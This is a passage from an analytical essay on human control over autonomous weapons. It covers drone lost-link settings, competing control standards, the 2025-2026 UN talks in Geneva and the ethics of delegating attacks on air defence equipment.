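A carrier can also use the settings in sequence. It might wait for five minutes and then return, or continue observing until it reaches a fuel limit. The first three settings preserve human control over weapons because the carrier holds its fire, but they also let an enemy stop the attack by disrupting the link.

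Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise when it does. They point out that prior control gives people more time to think but less knowledge of the circumstances. A lost-link setting is a form of prior control. The missing knowledge hardly matters if the carrier is set to return home, because flying home rarely harms people on the ground, but it matters far more if the carrier is set to continue an attack.

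The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) uses an invented case about a small attack drone to illustrate the problem. The drone's operator selects an enemy armoured vehicle, switches on autonomous mode and confirms the attack. The video cuts out several hundred metres before the drone reaches the vehicle. She cannot tell whether the drone is still attacking, and nobody can abort the attack. A colleague watching through a second drone then tells her that the vehicle has been immobilised. If he had seen friendly soldiers beside it, he would have understood the situation but been unable to stop the attack.

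Wood and colleagues use the term "last mile targeting" for software that takes over in this way after the connection fails. Such an attack still carries out a human decision if the drone hits the vehicle the operator chose. The agency asks what happens if the software loses track of that vehicle. The drone might try to find it again or look for another target. If it picks a similar vehicle nearby, the software has selected the target, and the operator's approval no longer covers the attack.

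Designers can make an approval expire once the information it was based on may be out of date. For example, the carrier could continue only if it has tracked the same vehicle without interruption, nothing new has appeared beside it and less than 30 seconds have passed since the operator's last clear image. Otherwise it would hold its fire. A sensible time limit would depend on the place. A radar on an empty headland will probably look much the same two minutes later, while a bus could pull up beside one in a town within seconds. The check for new objects depends on recognition software, which can miss people.

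Under US Directive 3000.09, too, a carrier that had lost its link would have to stop if it overran its intended time or area, because it couldn't get the operator's input.

Links can also fail in part. An operator may receive video but be unable to send orders, or her orders may arrive while the image she sees is ten seconds old. In both cases she may think she is still supervising the attack. The carrier should therefore confirm each order it receives, and the display should show the age of the image. According to the European Defence Agency, operators may also be unsure at what level of autonomy a drone is operating and when they can take back control.

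This uncertainty is greatest when the link recovers. The operator then has to find out where the carrier has been, what it has seen and whether it has fired. If four carriers reconnect at once and each takes her 40 seconds, the last one waits two minutes. During that time it has a working link but no effective supervisor, so it should keep holding its fire until she has checked it.

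## Meaningful human control and the competing standards

A carrier that waits for its supervisor's check before firing is plainly under human control, but it is harder to say whether a carrier is still under control if it has lost its link and continues an attack someone approved a minute ago. "Meaningful human control" is the best-known standard for such cases. Researchers and governments have proposed several alternatives, partly because they disagree about how far a person can exercise control in advance.

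### Where the phrase comes from

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty article on reviewing new weapons. By 2014 it had become a central theme at United Nations talks in Geneva. The same chapter also credits the concept to Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology who published on it in 2018. Both accounts can be true if the campaign group coined the phrase and the philosophers later developed a theory of it.

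The word "meaningful" was useful to campaigners because it excludes a person who presses a button without understanding what will happen, and because governments could support it without first agreeing on everything else that control requires. Its vagueness is a problem for engineers and courts. Liu and Xu write that "meaningful human control" has no universally accepted definition and is not part of international humanitarian law, and they report that the United States criticises it as subjective and ambiguous. American policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is not much more precise.

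### A launcher beside a farmhouse

The standards are easiest to compare on a single case. A payload operator finds an enemy launcher in an open field with nobody near it, and the mission commander authorises a missile attack. The carrier's link fails before it releases the missile. The launcher then drives 800 metres and parks beside a farmhouse with a family inside. The carrier's camera follows the launcher, so the software is still tracking the right vehicle, but the fighter crew don't know it has moved.

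The launcher is still a military objective, so an attack on it could be lawful if it passed the proportionality test. With the link down, the commander can't apply that test to the farmhouse, and he can influence the outcome only through what he and others decided earlier.

Two hypothetical carriers in this situation have different orders. One fires because its order was to attack this launcher, which is still in view. The other holds its fire because its order also forbade an attack if the launcher had moved more than 100 metres or was within 300 metres of a building. These distances are invented.

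### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their account on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that a person can control an action even if they couldn't have done otherwise. For example, a driver who steers right, unaware that a fault would have taken the car right anyway, still guides the car even though she couldn't have gone left. As Liu and Xu explain the theory, a person has this "guidance control" if the process behind the action responds to reasons for and against it, especially strong ones, and is the person's own.

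This suits weapons that nobody can recall, because it does not make control depend on being able to intervene at the last moment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory from one person to a system of people and machines, and set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: its actions trace back to at least one person who understands what it can do and understands their own moral responsibility for it.

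Engineers can test for tracking by changing one fact at a time. For example, they could place the same launcher in an empty field and then beside a house. Suppose the commander's reasons support an attack only in the field. A carrier that fires in both places doesn't track his reasons. If it fires only in the field, it responds to this particular reason without needing a communications link.

A carrier can respond to one reason and miss others. Software that detects buildings may overlook people sleeping in a tent. A carrier that always holds fire near buildings also fails to track the commander's reasons if the launcher is about to shoot down a crewed aircraft and he would have accepted the risk to the family. To track both the threat to the aircraft and the risk to the family, it would have to judge proportionality, which Koch and Singer both doubt software can do. The commander can only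 choose which kind of mistake to accept, and a limit based on buildings will also stop some lawful attacks beside empty barns.

The tracing condition requires at least one person to have understood the system. If the commander knew that the carrier would continue without a link and sent it over farmland anyway, a strike on the launcher traces back to him. If he believed, because of a faulty briefing, that it would hold its fire, he didn't understand the system. The condition could still be met if an engineer understood the system, which is awkward for armed forces because they expect the commander to answer for the attack.

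Another difficulty is deciding whose reasons count. If a commander didn't care about the family, a carrier that fired would still be tracking that commander's reasons. The phrase "relevant moral reasons" is meant to exclude such indifference, but somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant. The law of war sets a minimum by obliging every commander to take the family into account.

### Meaningful human command

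Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, researchers in Australia, argue in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and leads to micro-management. They want to replace it with meaningful human command, based on the mission command philosophy that NATO has adopted. Under mission command, a leader explains the purpose of an operation and the intended result, sets limits and an acceptable level of risk, and lets subordinates decide how to proceed.

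Hepworth and colleagues describe four functions of mission command: establishing intent, settling roles and responsibilities, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. In the farmhouse case the commander can complete the first three before take-off. Monitoring stops when the link fails, so the carrier's behaviour then depends on how well he did those three.

A human subordinate can fill gaps in an order. A pilot told to destroy the launcher so that the strike group can pass would understand, without being told, that the commander does not want a family killed once the strike group has turned back. The carrier has only the limits that people gave it, so a commander needs to be more explicit with a carrier than with a pilot, although mission command is meant to free him from giving detailed instructions. Hepworth and colleagues recognise this difference, and when they assess whether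 machines can meet the principles of mission command, they answer "Yes and No" for several of them, depending on the context.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, an earlier chapter with the same main title, Devitt (2023) offers a method for writing such orders. She compares them to advance care directives, in which patients record the treatment they want in case they become unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", commanders would authorise a system's future actions after careful thought and with expert advice. They would first work with the system in training, simulations and trials, until they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets and that people would be accountable for its use.

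Devitt also proposes slowing down the simulation for systems that act faster than people can think, so that people can examine each decision. The simulation would run faster than real time for a system that does very little for days, such as an underwater surveillance vehicle. She doesn't specify legal limits for particular weapons, so the people writing each directive would have to set them.

In the farmhouse case, a commander could rehearse a link failure with a moving launcher and then write the limit on buildings into the directive. If the carrier then holds its fire, the commander has exercised control in advance. If nobody thought of buildings and the carrier fires, the commander is still responsible for an inadequate order, but his control was hardly meaningful. Planners have no excuse for missing this case, since launchers move and farmland has houses. They might more easily fail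 to foresee a group of refugees resting beside the launcher.

The medical comparison has limits. A patient decides about her own body, whereas the family in the farmhouse has agreed to nothing. A doctor can also ask whether the patient meant her directive to cover an unusual situation. These differences are a reason to have the carrier hold its fire whenever the directive doesn't clearly cover what it has detected. They don't refute Devitt's proposal, because she offers the comparison to encourage creative thinking about the process.

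### Accountable responsibility and the life cycle

Koch, the chief scientist behind the German demonstrator, thinks meaningful human control must mean more than having a person in or on the loop. He considers "accountable responsibility" more fundamental. This fits his view that fully automated weapons on uncrewed aircraft may sometimes be justifiable, since people can answer for a machine's action without having approved it at the time.

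Koch doesn't discuss a case like the farmhouse, but the idea has fairly clear implications for one. Somebody would have to understand how the carrier behaves after losing its link and accept responsibility for that behaviour. The carrier would have to behave as it had in testing, and record the commander's last image, his order, the time of the link failure and the launcher's route. Investigators could then establish whether he had taken a reasonable risk.

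They could do this just as well after the missile had hit the house. The prospect of an investigation gives people a reason to be careful, and a force without records will struggle to learn from its mistakes. But accountability can be complete even if nobody could have prevented the attack, so accountability is better as a supplement to control than as a replacement for it.

Research for NATO has looked at control over a longer period. In a 2019 paper for the alliance's research organisation, Boardman and Butcher defined control in terms of people's capacity to make timely, informed choices that influence a system and prevent harm now or in the future. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control from real-time control, and likewise treat control as something that several people exercise from design to use.

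Several people could have protected the family at different stages. The designers could have enabled the carrier to detect buildings near its target. The testers could have moved a target during a simulated link failure, and the lawyers who reviewed the weapon could have ruled out its use over farmland. The planners chose the lost-link setting, and the commander chose to send the carrier. One person's omission doesn't have to be fatal, because a commander who knows the carrier ignores buildings can keep it away from them.

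The number of stages is reassuring only if people at each one do their own checking. Suppose each of five stages has a 60% chance of preventing the strike, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%.

If all five depend on the same test report, and the report is wrong 40% of the time, the chance is only 60%. These illustrative figures show how a long list of responsible people can protect the family no better than one careful person.

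### A button at the last second

The military ethics essay that criticised "responsible AI" asked whether control can be more than a green or red button at the last second. The farmhouse case illustrates this concern if the link is restored. Two seconds before release, the commander receives an image in which trees hide most of the house. He has a red button but doesn't press it. He is on the loop, but he can protect the family little better than if the link had stayed down.

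The criticism is a sound objection to relying on a late veto alone, but a late veto could still be useful if the operator had a minute and a clear image.

The table gives a reading of each standard, assuming that nobody had considered buildings in the case where the carrier fires.

| Standard | What it requires of the carrier | Did control exist if the carrier fires? | Did control exist if it holds its fire? |
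|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and tracing | Its behaviour changes with the facts that matter to the people responsible | No | Yes, if someone understood the limit and their responsibility for it |
| Meaningful human command | It stays within orders and limits set in advance | Only in name | Yes |
| Accountable responsibility | It behaves as tested and records what happened | Possibly, if an informed person accepted the risk | Yes, if an informed person chose the limit |
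| Control across the life cycle | It incorporates precautions from design, testing and planning | Doubtful, because people missed the danger at every stage | Yes |
| Criticism of the last-second button | It leaves people enough time and knowledge to decide | No | Yes, if people set the limit with care |

None of the standards requires a working link at the moment of attack. The commander can have control without a link if the carrier stops the attack when the facts behind the decision to attack change.

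### The draft of December 2025

Governments have negotiated over similar questions in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 128-party treaty on weapons that may cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. In 2023 the parties gave a group of governmental experts three years to draft "elements of an instrument" by consensus, but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding.

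By then "meaningful" was falling out of use. The *Rolling text* (2025), the 18 December draft by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), instead used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for what was "needed to ensure the use and effects of LAWS are in compliance" with international law. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the final session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

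The draft was more specific than its main phrase suggests. Among other things, states should:

- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention
- ensure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can deactivate or destroy itself
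- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

In the farmhouse case, limiting the types of target would not protect the family, because the launcher would still be a permitted type. A perimeter that excluded the farm would help, as would a time limit that expired before the missile was fired. The commander can't deactivate the carrier without a link, but a carrier that disarmed itself on losing contact would satisfy the draft.

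None of these measures expressly requires a carrier to check what is near its target. A separate provision comes closer by prohibiting the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack can't be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Sending a carrier that doesn't account for buildings to search for mobile launchers over inhabited farmland could well violate that provision.

### Why delegates argued about word order

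The draft left open when people had to exercise judgement. In 2025 the group's chair had asked whether they could do so before a weapon selected and engaged a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The question dominated part of the final session, which ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one of the debates, records the arguments but may contain wrong words.

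The chair proposed reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed this because the old order could suggest continuing human control over a weapon while it operates. Pakistan objected that only the judgment would then be explicitly human, so a reader might think a machine could control itself.

The proposal also allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would be lawful. Norway's delegate feared that a decision before activation would then be enough. He pointed out that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care, and therefore a new assessment when circumstances change. The launcher's arrival at the farmhouse is such a change. Norway wanted people to remain able to act on their judgements, including after circumstances change.

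Singapore's delegate had criticised similar wording from Ireland, arguing that people would need constant control to keep this capacity throughout an operation, which contradicts the idea of autonomy. He cited an air defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds. Norway replied that people need to be able to apply a judgement only when the law requires one.

Singapore's example is strong for a weapon that defends people against incoming missiles, because waiting could be fatal. It is weaker for a carrier searching for launchers, which can usually hold its fire and lose only a chance to strike.

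Pakistan usefully distinguished taking care from having the capacity to restrain a carrier. A commander can take all due care and still use a carrier that nobody can restrain. If the law requires only care, he fulfils his duty by checking the open field and authorising the attack, but if it also requires capacity, he needs a carrier that he can stop or that stops itself.

The American position was closer to accepting control in advance. According to Pakistan's delegate, the United States had proposed that people give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before they use the weapon. Israel's delegate said the Americans also wanted people to consider the relevant factors in good faith, using the information reasonably available at the time. On that approach, the commander would be judged mainly on whether he had taken reasonable precautions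 before the link failed. He might meet that standard even if the carrier fired, provided he had good reason to think the launcher would stay in the field.

Israel went further and argued that the law does not require a human determination for each use. Bangladesh and Nigeria worried that the word "indirectly" could excuse human involvement that was merely procedural or nominal.

The International Committee of the Red Cross took a position between these. It agreed that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but insisted that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. A carrier that held its fire at the farmhouse would meet that requirement, and one that fired would probably not. The committee also wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, which would rule out attacks on hired lorries and power stations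 but not on the launcher, wherever it was parked.

### What the states adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September, keeping the reversed phrase "control and human judgment". The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result at a preparatory meeting a week later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that the elements require such control and judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", and that they specify how people exercise them. According to the Italian delegate, people may do so directly or indirectly.

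Both sides could find support for their positions in this. The United States praised it for explaining why control and human judgement are necessary. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said shortly before the adoption that it did not read the phrase as creating a new legal standard or requiring constant direct control.

The definition of an autonomous weapon may matter more to the designers of carriers. Before the adoption, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its main purpose. He also distinguished, much as US Directive 3000.09 does, between a group of targets that people have identified themselves and a class of targets from which the system chooses. A carrier that can attack only the launcher its commander selected is therefore probably not an autonomous weapon. If that was all the carrier in the farmhouse case could do, the elements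 would probably not cover it, though the law of war would still apply to the attack.

The final text is weaker than the December draft. Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The group removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch adds that the text now covers only international humanitarian law. That may overstate the loss, because the chair's phrase is wider, and Norway's delegate had understood similar American wording to include human rights law where it applies in war.

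The group had already dropped a provision against making or acquiring autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. France's delegate later listed other omissions, including limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters. Those limits had been in the December draft, and Türkiye was still commenting on mission parameters hours before the adoption, so they were apparently removed very late.

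The loss of predictability is probably the most serious of these changes for a commander. He can exercise control in advance only if he knows how the carrier will behave once he can't reach it. In a working paper for the session, the ICRC (2026) had urged the group to keep the predictability requirement because it helped to put the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. A similar requirement has survived. According to the chair, it must be possible to understand how such weapons will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. A force that had never tested its carrier against a moving launcher during a link failure could hardly claim that understanding.

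The adopted elements don't settle the farmhouse case. A government could argue that its commander exercised control indirectly when he authorised the attack, while a critic could reply that nobody judged the attack that actually took place. Norway's wording would have made the government's argument much harder to defend.

### The dispute over a treaty

The elements are not binding. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties (about 55%). The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can still block a mandate.

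At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria, Switzerland, South Africa, Panama and others argued for negotiations. The Austrian delegate wanted legal clarity and warned against many differing national interpretations. Switzerland favoured a binding instrument but could accept a mix of binding and political commitments. France was also open to a negotiating mandate and willing to compromise.

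Russia saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. Its delegate also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Israel had argued that existing law is sufficient, and Türkiye opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. India wanted further discussion, warned against stigmatising new technology and asked others to respect states' different security situations. The United States asked for several more years of expert work on how existing law applies and for voluntary exchanges about national practice. China and Britain supported a new mandate that everyone could accept but did not call for a treaty at that meeting.

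The convention's review conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Over the next two years, the experts are to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reported that Brazil, Austria, New Zealand and four other countries had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and the conference chose the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate".

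Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. The Red Cross committee regretted the lack of a mandate and noted that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. Many of those states may have little influence over how the main military powers build their weapons, and a treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

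The rule of proportionality already protects civilians near a target, as opponents of a treaty argue, but courts usually apply it to a particular attack after it has happened. A treaty could require states to build and test carriers so that they hold their fire when they lose contact and the target's surroundings change. Reviewing new weapons under Article 36 might lead a careful state to the same result, but each state conducts its own review and need not publish it.

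## May an attack on air defence equipment be left to a machine?

The elements adopted in Geneva allow a commander to exercise control indirectly, through limits he sets before the launch. Whether he may then leave the attack itself to a carrier is also a moral question, and air defence equipment is probably the best case for answering yes. The argument is for bounded delegation, in which people set the limits and software selects and attacks targets within them:

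1. Air defence equipment is military by nature.
2. Sensors can identify it well enough.
3. Commanders can limit the area and duration of an attack so that civilians are rarely at risk.
4. Waiting for a human decision costs the lives of aircrew or the success of the mission.
5. Therefore, a commander may delegate an attack on such equipment to a machine within those limits.

The conclusion follows only if nothing else counts against delegation. A critic could accept the first four statements and still object that soldiers die in these attacks, that there may be no one to hold responsible for a mistake, or that the enemy may misread the attack.

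Current practice partly supports the argument. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships. But they mostly use them where there are no civilians, many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time. A carrier that searches enemy territory without a communications link has the same kind of target, but it moves and nobody can supervise it in real time.

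### Radars, launchers and the lorries around them

The ICRC agrees that military radars and weapon systems are military by nature, and says this matters especially for autonomous weapons because the commander doesn't know at launch which object the weapon will attack, or when. He therefore needs targets whose legal status won't change in the meantime. A fire-control radar will almost certainly still be a military objective in an hour, but a hired lorry may not be. The committee gives the example of a weapon that searches for utility trucks used by enemy soldiers. Similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians could easily trigger it.

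The first premise therefore holds for radars and launchers but not for much of the equipment that supports them, such as hired lorries or a power station that also supplies a town. Defenders of delegation can take such equipment off the machine's target list and leave decisions about it to people. This would make little difference to a single mission, because most batteries struggle to guide missiles without a radar, however much fuel they have, but it would matter more in a long campaign against the whole air defence system.

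Even a correctly identified air defence vehicle may not be a legitimate target. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, points out that children climb on decommissioned tanks in playgrounds and that neutral forces are sometimes present in a war zone. He concludes that whether a target is legitimate depends on context, often political context. A launcher could likewise be in a museum or belong to a neutral neighbour. Planners can deal with many of these cases before take-off, since they know where the borders and museums are, and a museum exhibit doesn't transmit. They can't know in advance whether a crew will abandon its launcher or a ceasefire will begin while the carrier is out of contact.

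### Identification when the enemy tries to deceive

Decoys and unfamiliar ground can quickly degrade recognition, as the earlier evidence showed. The ICRC adds hacking, spoofing and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, and for these reasons considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. It expects users to understand how the sensors work, how weather and darkness affect them, and how the weapon reacts to deception. In its view, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon without knowing what besides the intended target could trigger it is making an indiscriminate attack.

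Designers therefore have to choose between a weapon that compares radar signals with a stored list, which is fairly predictable but can't detect anything else nearby, and image software, which can detect a bus beside the radar but makes mistakes that are harder to predict. The committee wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and it considers weapons that use machine learning likely to be among them. It is most concerned about software that keeps learning after activation. Engineers can avoid that problem by freezing the software before take-off, but even they may be unable to explain why it labels a vehicle as a launcher.

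A supporter of autonomous attack could reply that the carrier should fire only when the image and the radar signal agree. Many of the remaining mistakes would be attacks on decoys, which waste a missile and often kill nobody. That is a good reply for decoys, but spoofing could also make the carrier attack an occupied civilian vehicle. To decide whether identification is good enough, a commander would need to know how often the software is wrong and what the carrier hits when it is.

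### How small and how short the attack has to be

The ICRC treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, although it acknowledges that others define the start of an attack differently. Under the ICRC's view, the commander must be satisfied at activation that any strike the carrier might make, anywhere in the search area and at any time during the search, would be lawful.

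A weapon that finds its own targets can search a large area. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes LOCAAS, a small jet-powered weapon that the US Air Force was developing to find and attack surface-to-air missile systems, among other targets. It was to search an area of 33 square miles (about 85 square kilometres). An area of that size might be uninhabited in a desert, but in much of Europe it would contain several villages.

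A simple model shows how area and duration interact. If civilian vehicles arrive near a radar at a steady average rate of r per hour, independently of each other, the chance that at least one arrives within t hours is

1 − exp(−r × t).

The rates in the table are illustrative.

| Time since a person last checked the site | Remote track, one vehicle every ten hours | Country road, one vehicle every ten minutes |
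|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.3% | 18% |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 95% |
| 2 hours | 18% | almost 100% |

Somebody is as likely to arrive during two hours on the remote track as during two minutes on the country road. A time limit therefore means little unless the commander also knows how busy the place is. The model gives only the chance that somebody arrives, not the number of people at risk, which would be much higher for a column of refugees than for a single car.

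The third premise says that civilians would rarely be at risk, but the committee asks for more. It wants a treaty that would restrict permitted autonomous weapons in these ways:

- They may attack only objects that are military by nature.
- Their users must limit the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- Their users may activate them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
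- A person must be able to supervise them, intervene in time and deactivate them, as far as this is feasible. Otherwise they need an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise themselves.

Mobile launchers make the condition about civilians hard to meet, because their crews can drive into a village after the carrier has left. The carrier could check the launcher's surroundings and hold its fire near buildings or people. This would prevent many bad attacks, but civilians' safety would again depend on recognition software, which the limits on area and time were supposed to make unnecessary. The condition is most plausibly met where launchers have no village to drive into, such as on an uninhabited island.

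The committee's reading of the law also supports delegation in one respect. If a force sends loitering weapons against enemy radars as part of a larger attack on the air defence system, the commander may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. He can therefore estimate the value of destroying a radar before he knows which one the weapon will find, but he still can't know who will be near it.

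### What waiting costs, and who set the timetable

In *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*, an interview in Ethics and Armed Forces, Koch and Ansgar Rieks, a retired general and former deputy chief of the German Air Force, both argue that restraint has moral drawbacks. Koch says that acting responsibly requires superior technology. Rieks argues that if his side banned AI and its opponents used it, he would have fulfilled his responsibility completely but would lose every conflict.

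This is a strong argument for using AI, but not for letting it attack alone. Rieks wants AI because it processes data fast enough for people to stay in the loop. He also says that sending something he can't control onto a changing battlefield, even for a few minutes, makes no operational sense. He thinks this holds even for someone with no interest in ethics.

Koch's example of a frigate comes closer to delegation. Sea-skimming missiles appear so late that the ship's defences have to run fully automatically. The commander decides when to switch them on, and wouldn't do so while visiting the Kiel Week regatta. The example supports delegating within limits when the target is an incoming missile and waiting could sink the ship, but a carrier that has found a parked launcher usually has more time.

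Sometimes nobody has time to check a target because a launcher is about to fire at a crewed aircraft. But a plan can also create this time pressure, for example if the strike group is due over the coast ten minutes after the carriers arrive. The planners could have sent the carriers an hour earlier, chosen another route or jammed the radars. The ICRC argues that the speed of an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse a commander from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon or method. If a slower weapon would let a person intervene and spare civilians, the law may require the commander to use it. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* applies the same reasoning to designers, who may have to build autonomous systems to work at human speed.

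Planners can answer that the slower plan may not be feasible. An hour of searching would warn the enemy and expose the carriers, and the strike group may have to fly at once because troops elsewhere are under attack. The committee itself defines feasible precautions as those that are practically possible, given both military and humanitarian needs. So waiting sometimes carries real risks, but a commander who cites them should be able to say which slower plans he rejected and why.

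Competition between states could make it harder to justify waiting for human approval. Sparrow expects weapons that need approval to be at a substantial disadvantage against weapons that don't, so once one state removes the human, every other state has an incentive to do the same. He considers this pressure strongest in air combat. A parked radar doesn't manoeuvre like a fighter, so the pressure to remove the people who judge ground targets should be weaker, except when the battery is about to fire.

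### The soldiers inside the launcher

Even if the target is correct and no civilian is near, an attack on a launcher or a crewed radar will probably kill the soldiers operating it. The dignity argument is that people should not be killed just because a machine has matched a pattern, and that a person should first recognise them as human beings and decide that their deaths are justified.

The best-known proposals for a ban largely leave out air defence crews. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that apply force to people directly "as opposed to against objects". *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, likewise demands a ban on anti-personnel systems. The coalition also wants binding rules on meaningful human control for other autonomous weapons. A weapon that searches for launchers is aimed at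 objects, although its designers know there are people inside. If dignity is the reason for protecting a soldier on foot, it is hard to see why he should lose that protection when he climbs into a launcher's cab.

The law protects a launcher crew who climb down and raise their hands, or who are too badly wounded to fight, although a soldier on foot can surrender more visibly. Software that looks only for the vehicle won't detect that the crew have surrendered or been wounded, but a payload operator might see it if her camera is close enough.

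A reply to Sparrow in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), rejects the moral distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons and argues that it is an illusion that autonomous weapons show less respect for enemy soldiers. An artillery crew usually knows nothing about the people its shells will kill, and the same is true of a pilot who fires a homing missile at a radar 50 kilometres away. The philosopher Leveringhaus also finds that some of the usual ethical arguments do not distinguish autonomous weapons from established ones, though he still considers autonomous weapons problematic at present.

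Sparrow concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics usually admit, and that the theory behind opposing it is weaker than they have claimed. He still thinks that theory is strong enough to justify a ban.

The disagreement is about what respect for the people killed requires. If it requires someone to accept responsibility for a death and give the family a reason, a commander can do this for a delegated attack. He could tell a mother that her son was operating a radar that threatened aircraft the commander had to send past it. If respect requires someone to consider the particular crew at the time of the attack, a delegated attack does not meet that requirement, and neither does one approved after two seconds by an operator who has looked only at the vehicle.

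### Who answers for a wrongful attack

Accepting responsibility is harder if nobody can fairly be held responsible. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misunderstood its orders. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft chose to attack.

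Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for each death. He concludes that weapons that choose their own targets are unethical, because no one can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. The designers may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and if it learns from experience, they couldn't have predicted what it would do. The commander sent it, but if the machine really chose its own target, he would be punished for a choice he didn't control. The machine can't be punished in any meaningful sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be fully responsible themselves.

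Simpson and Müller (2016) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that people who deploy a weapon that isn't competent to judge its targets are responsible for what it does. In the same way, adults who arm children are responsible for the killings that follow, and someone who gives a learner the car keys and lets her drive alone is responsible for the crash.

Simpson and Müller accept a smaller gap, in which someone may be responsible without being to blame. Engineers design a bridge to a required reliability, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a well-built bridge, the deaths may be nobody's fault. For a drug with rare side effects, one bad reaction doesn't show whether the drug meets its standard, so regulators have to look at many patients. A regulator could judge carriers the same way, by their record over many attacks.

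Simpson and Müller then see the crucial question as whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. They think some autonomous weapons will pass that test, and that governments have a duty to regulate their design. The test is hard for a carrier to pass, because the aircrew gain most of the safety while people living near the launcher may bear most of the added risk. A commander couldn't justify that distribution just by showing that fewer deaths were expected overall.

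Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, try to close the gap more directly by proposing that a person of high standing accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". This makes punishment less unfair because the person has volunteered, but it asks a lot of them if the weapon is unpredictable. It is more reasonable if the orders limit the carrier to one type of radar for half an hour. Wood (2024) argues that in almost all cases identifiable people are plainly responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for what follows. Königs asks critics to show both that responsibility gaps plausibly arise and that they would be a problem.

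How far Sparrow's argument applies depends on the carrier. He accepts that existing autonomous weapons are much like artillery that may miss, so the officer who uses them answers for the result. A carrier with frozen software, a short target list and a tested lost-link setting is similar to these weapons, but the comparison with artillery weakens as the software gets more freedom. Koch wants to allow more freedom in some cases. In the Ethics and Armed Forces interview he says that people have to let the AI "off the leash", especially with swarms of drones, because strict rules could prevent the unexpected move that wins. Rieks prefers to build a "limiting box" around the software that stops it whenever it does something it shouldn't.

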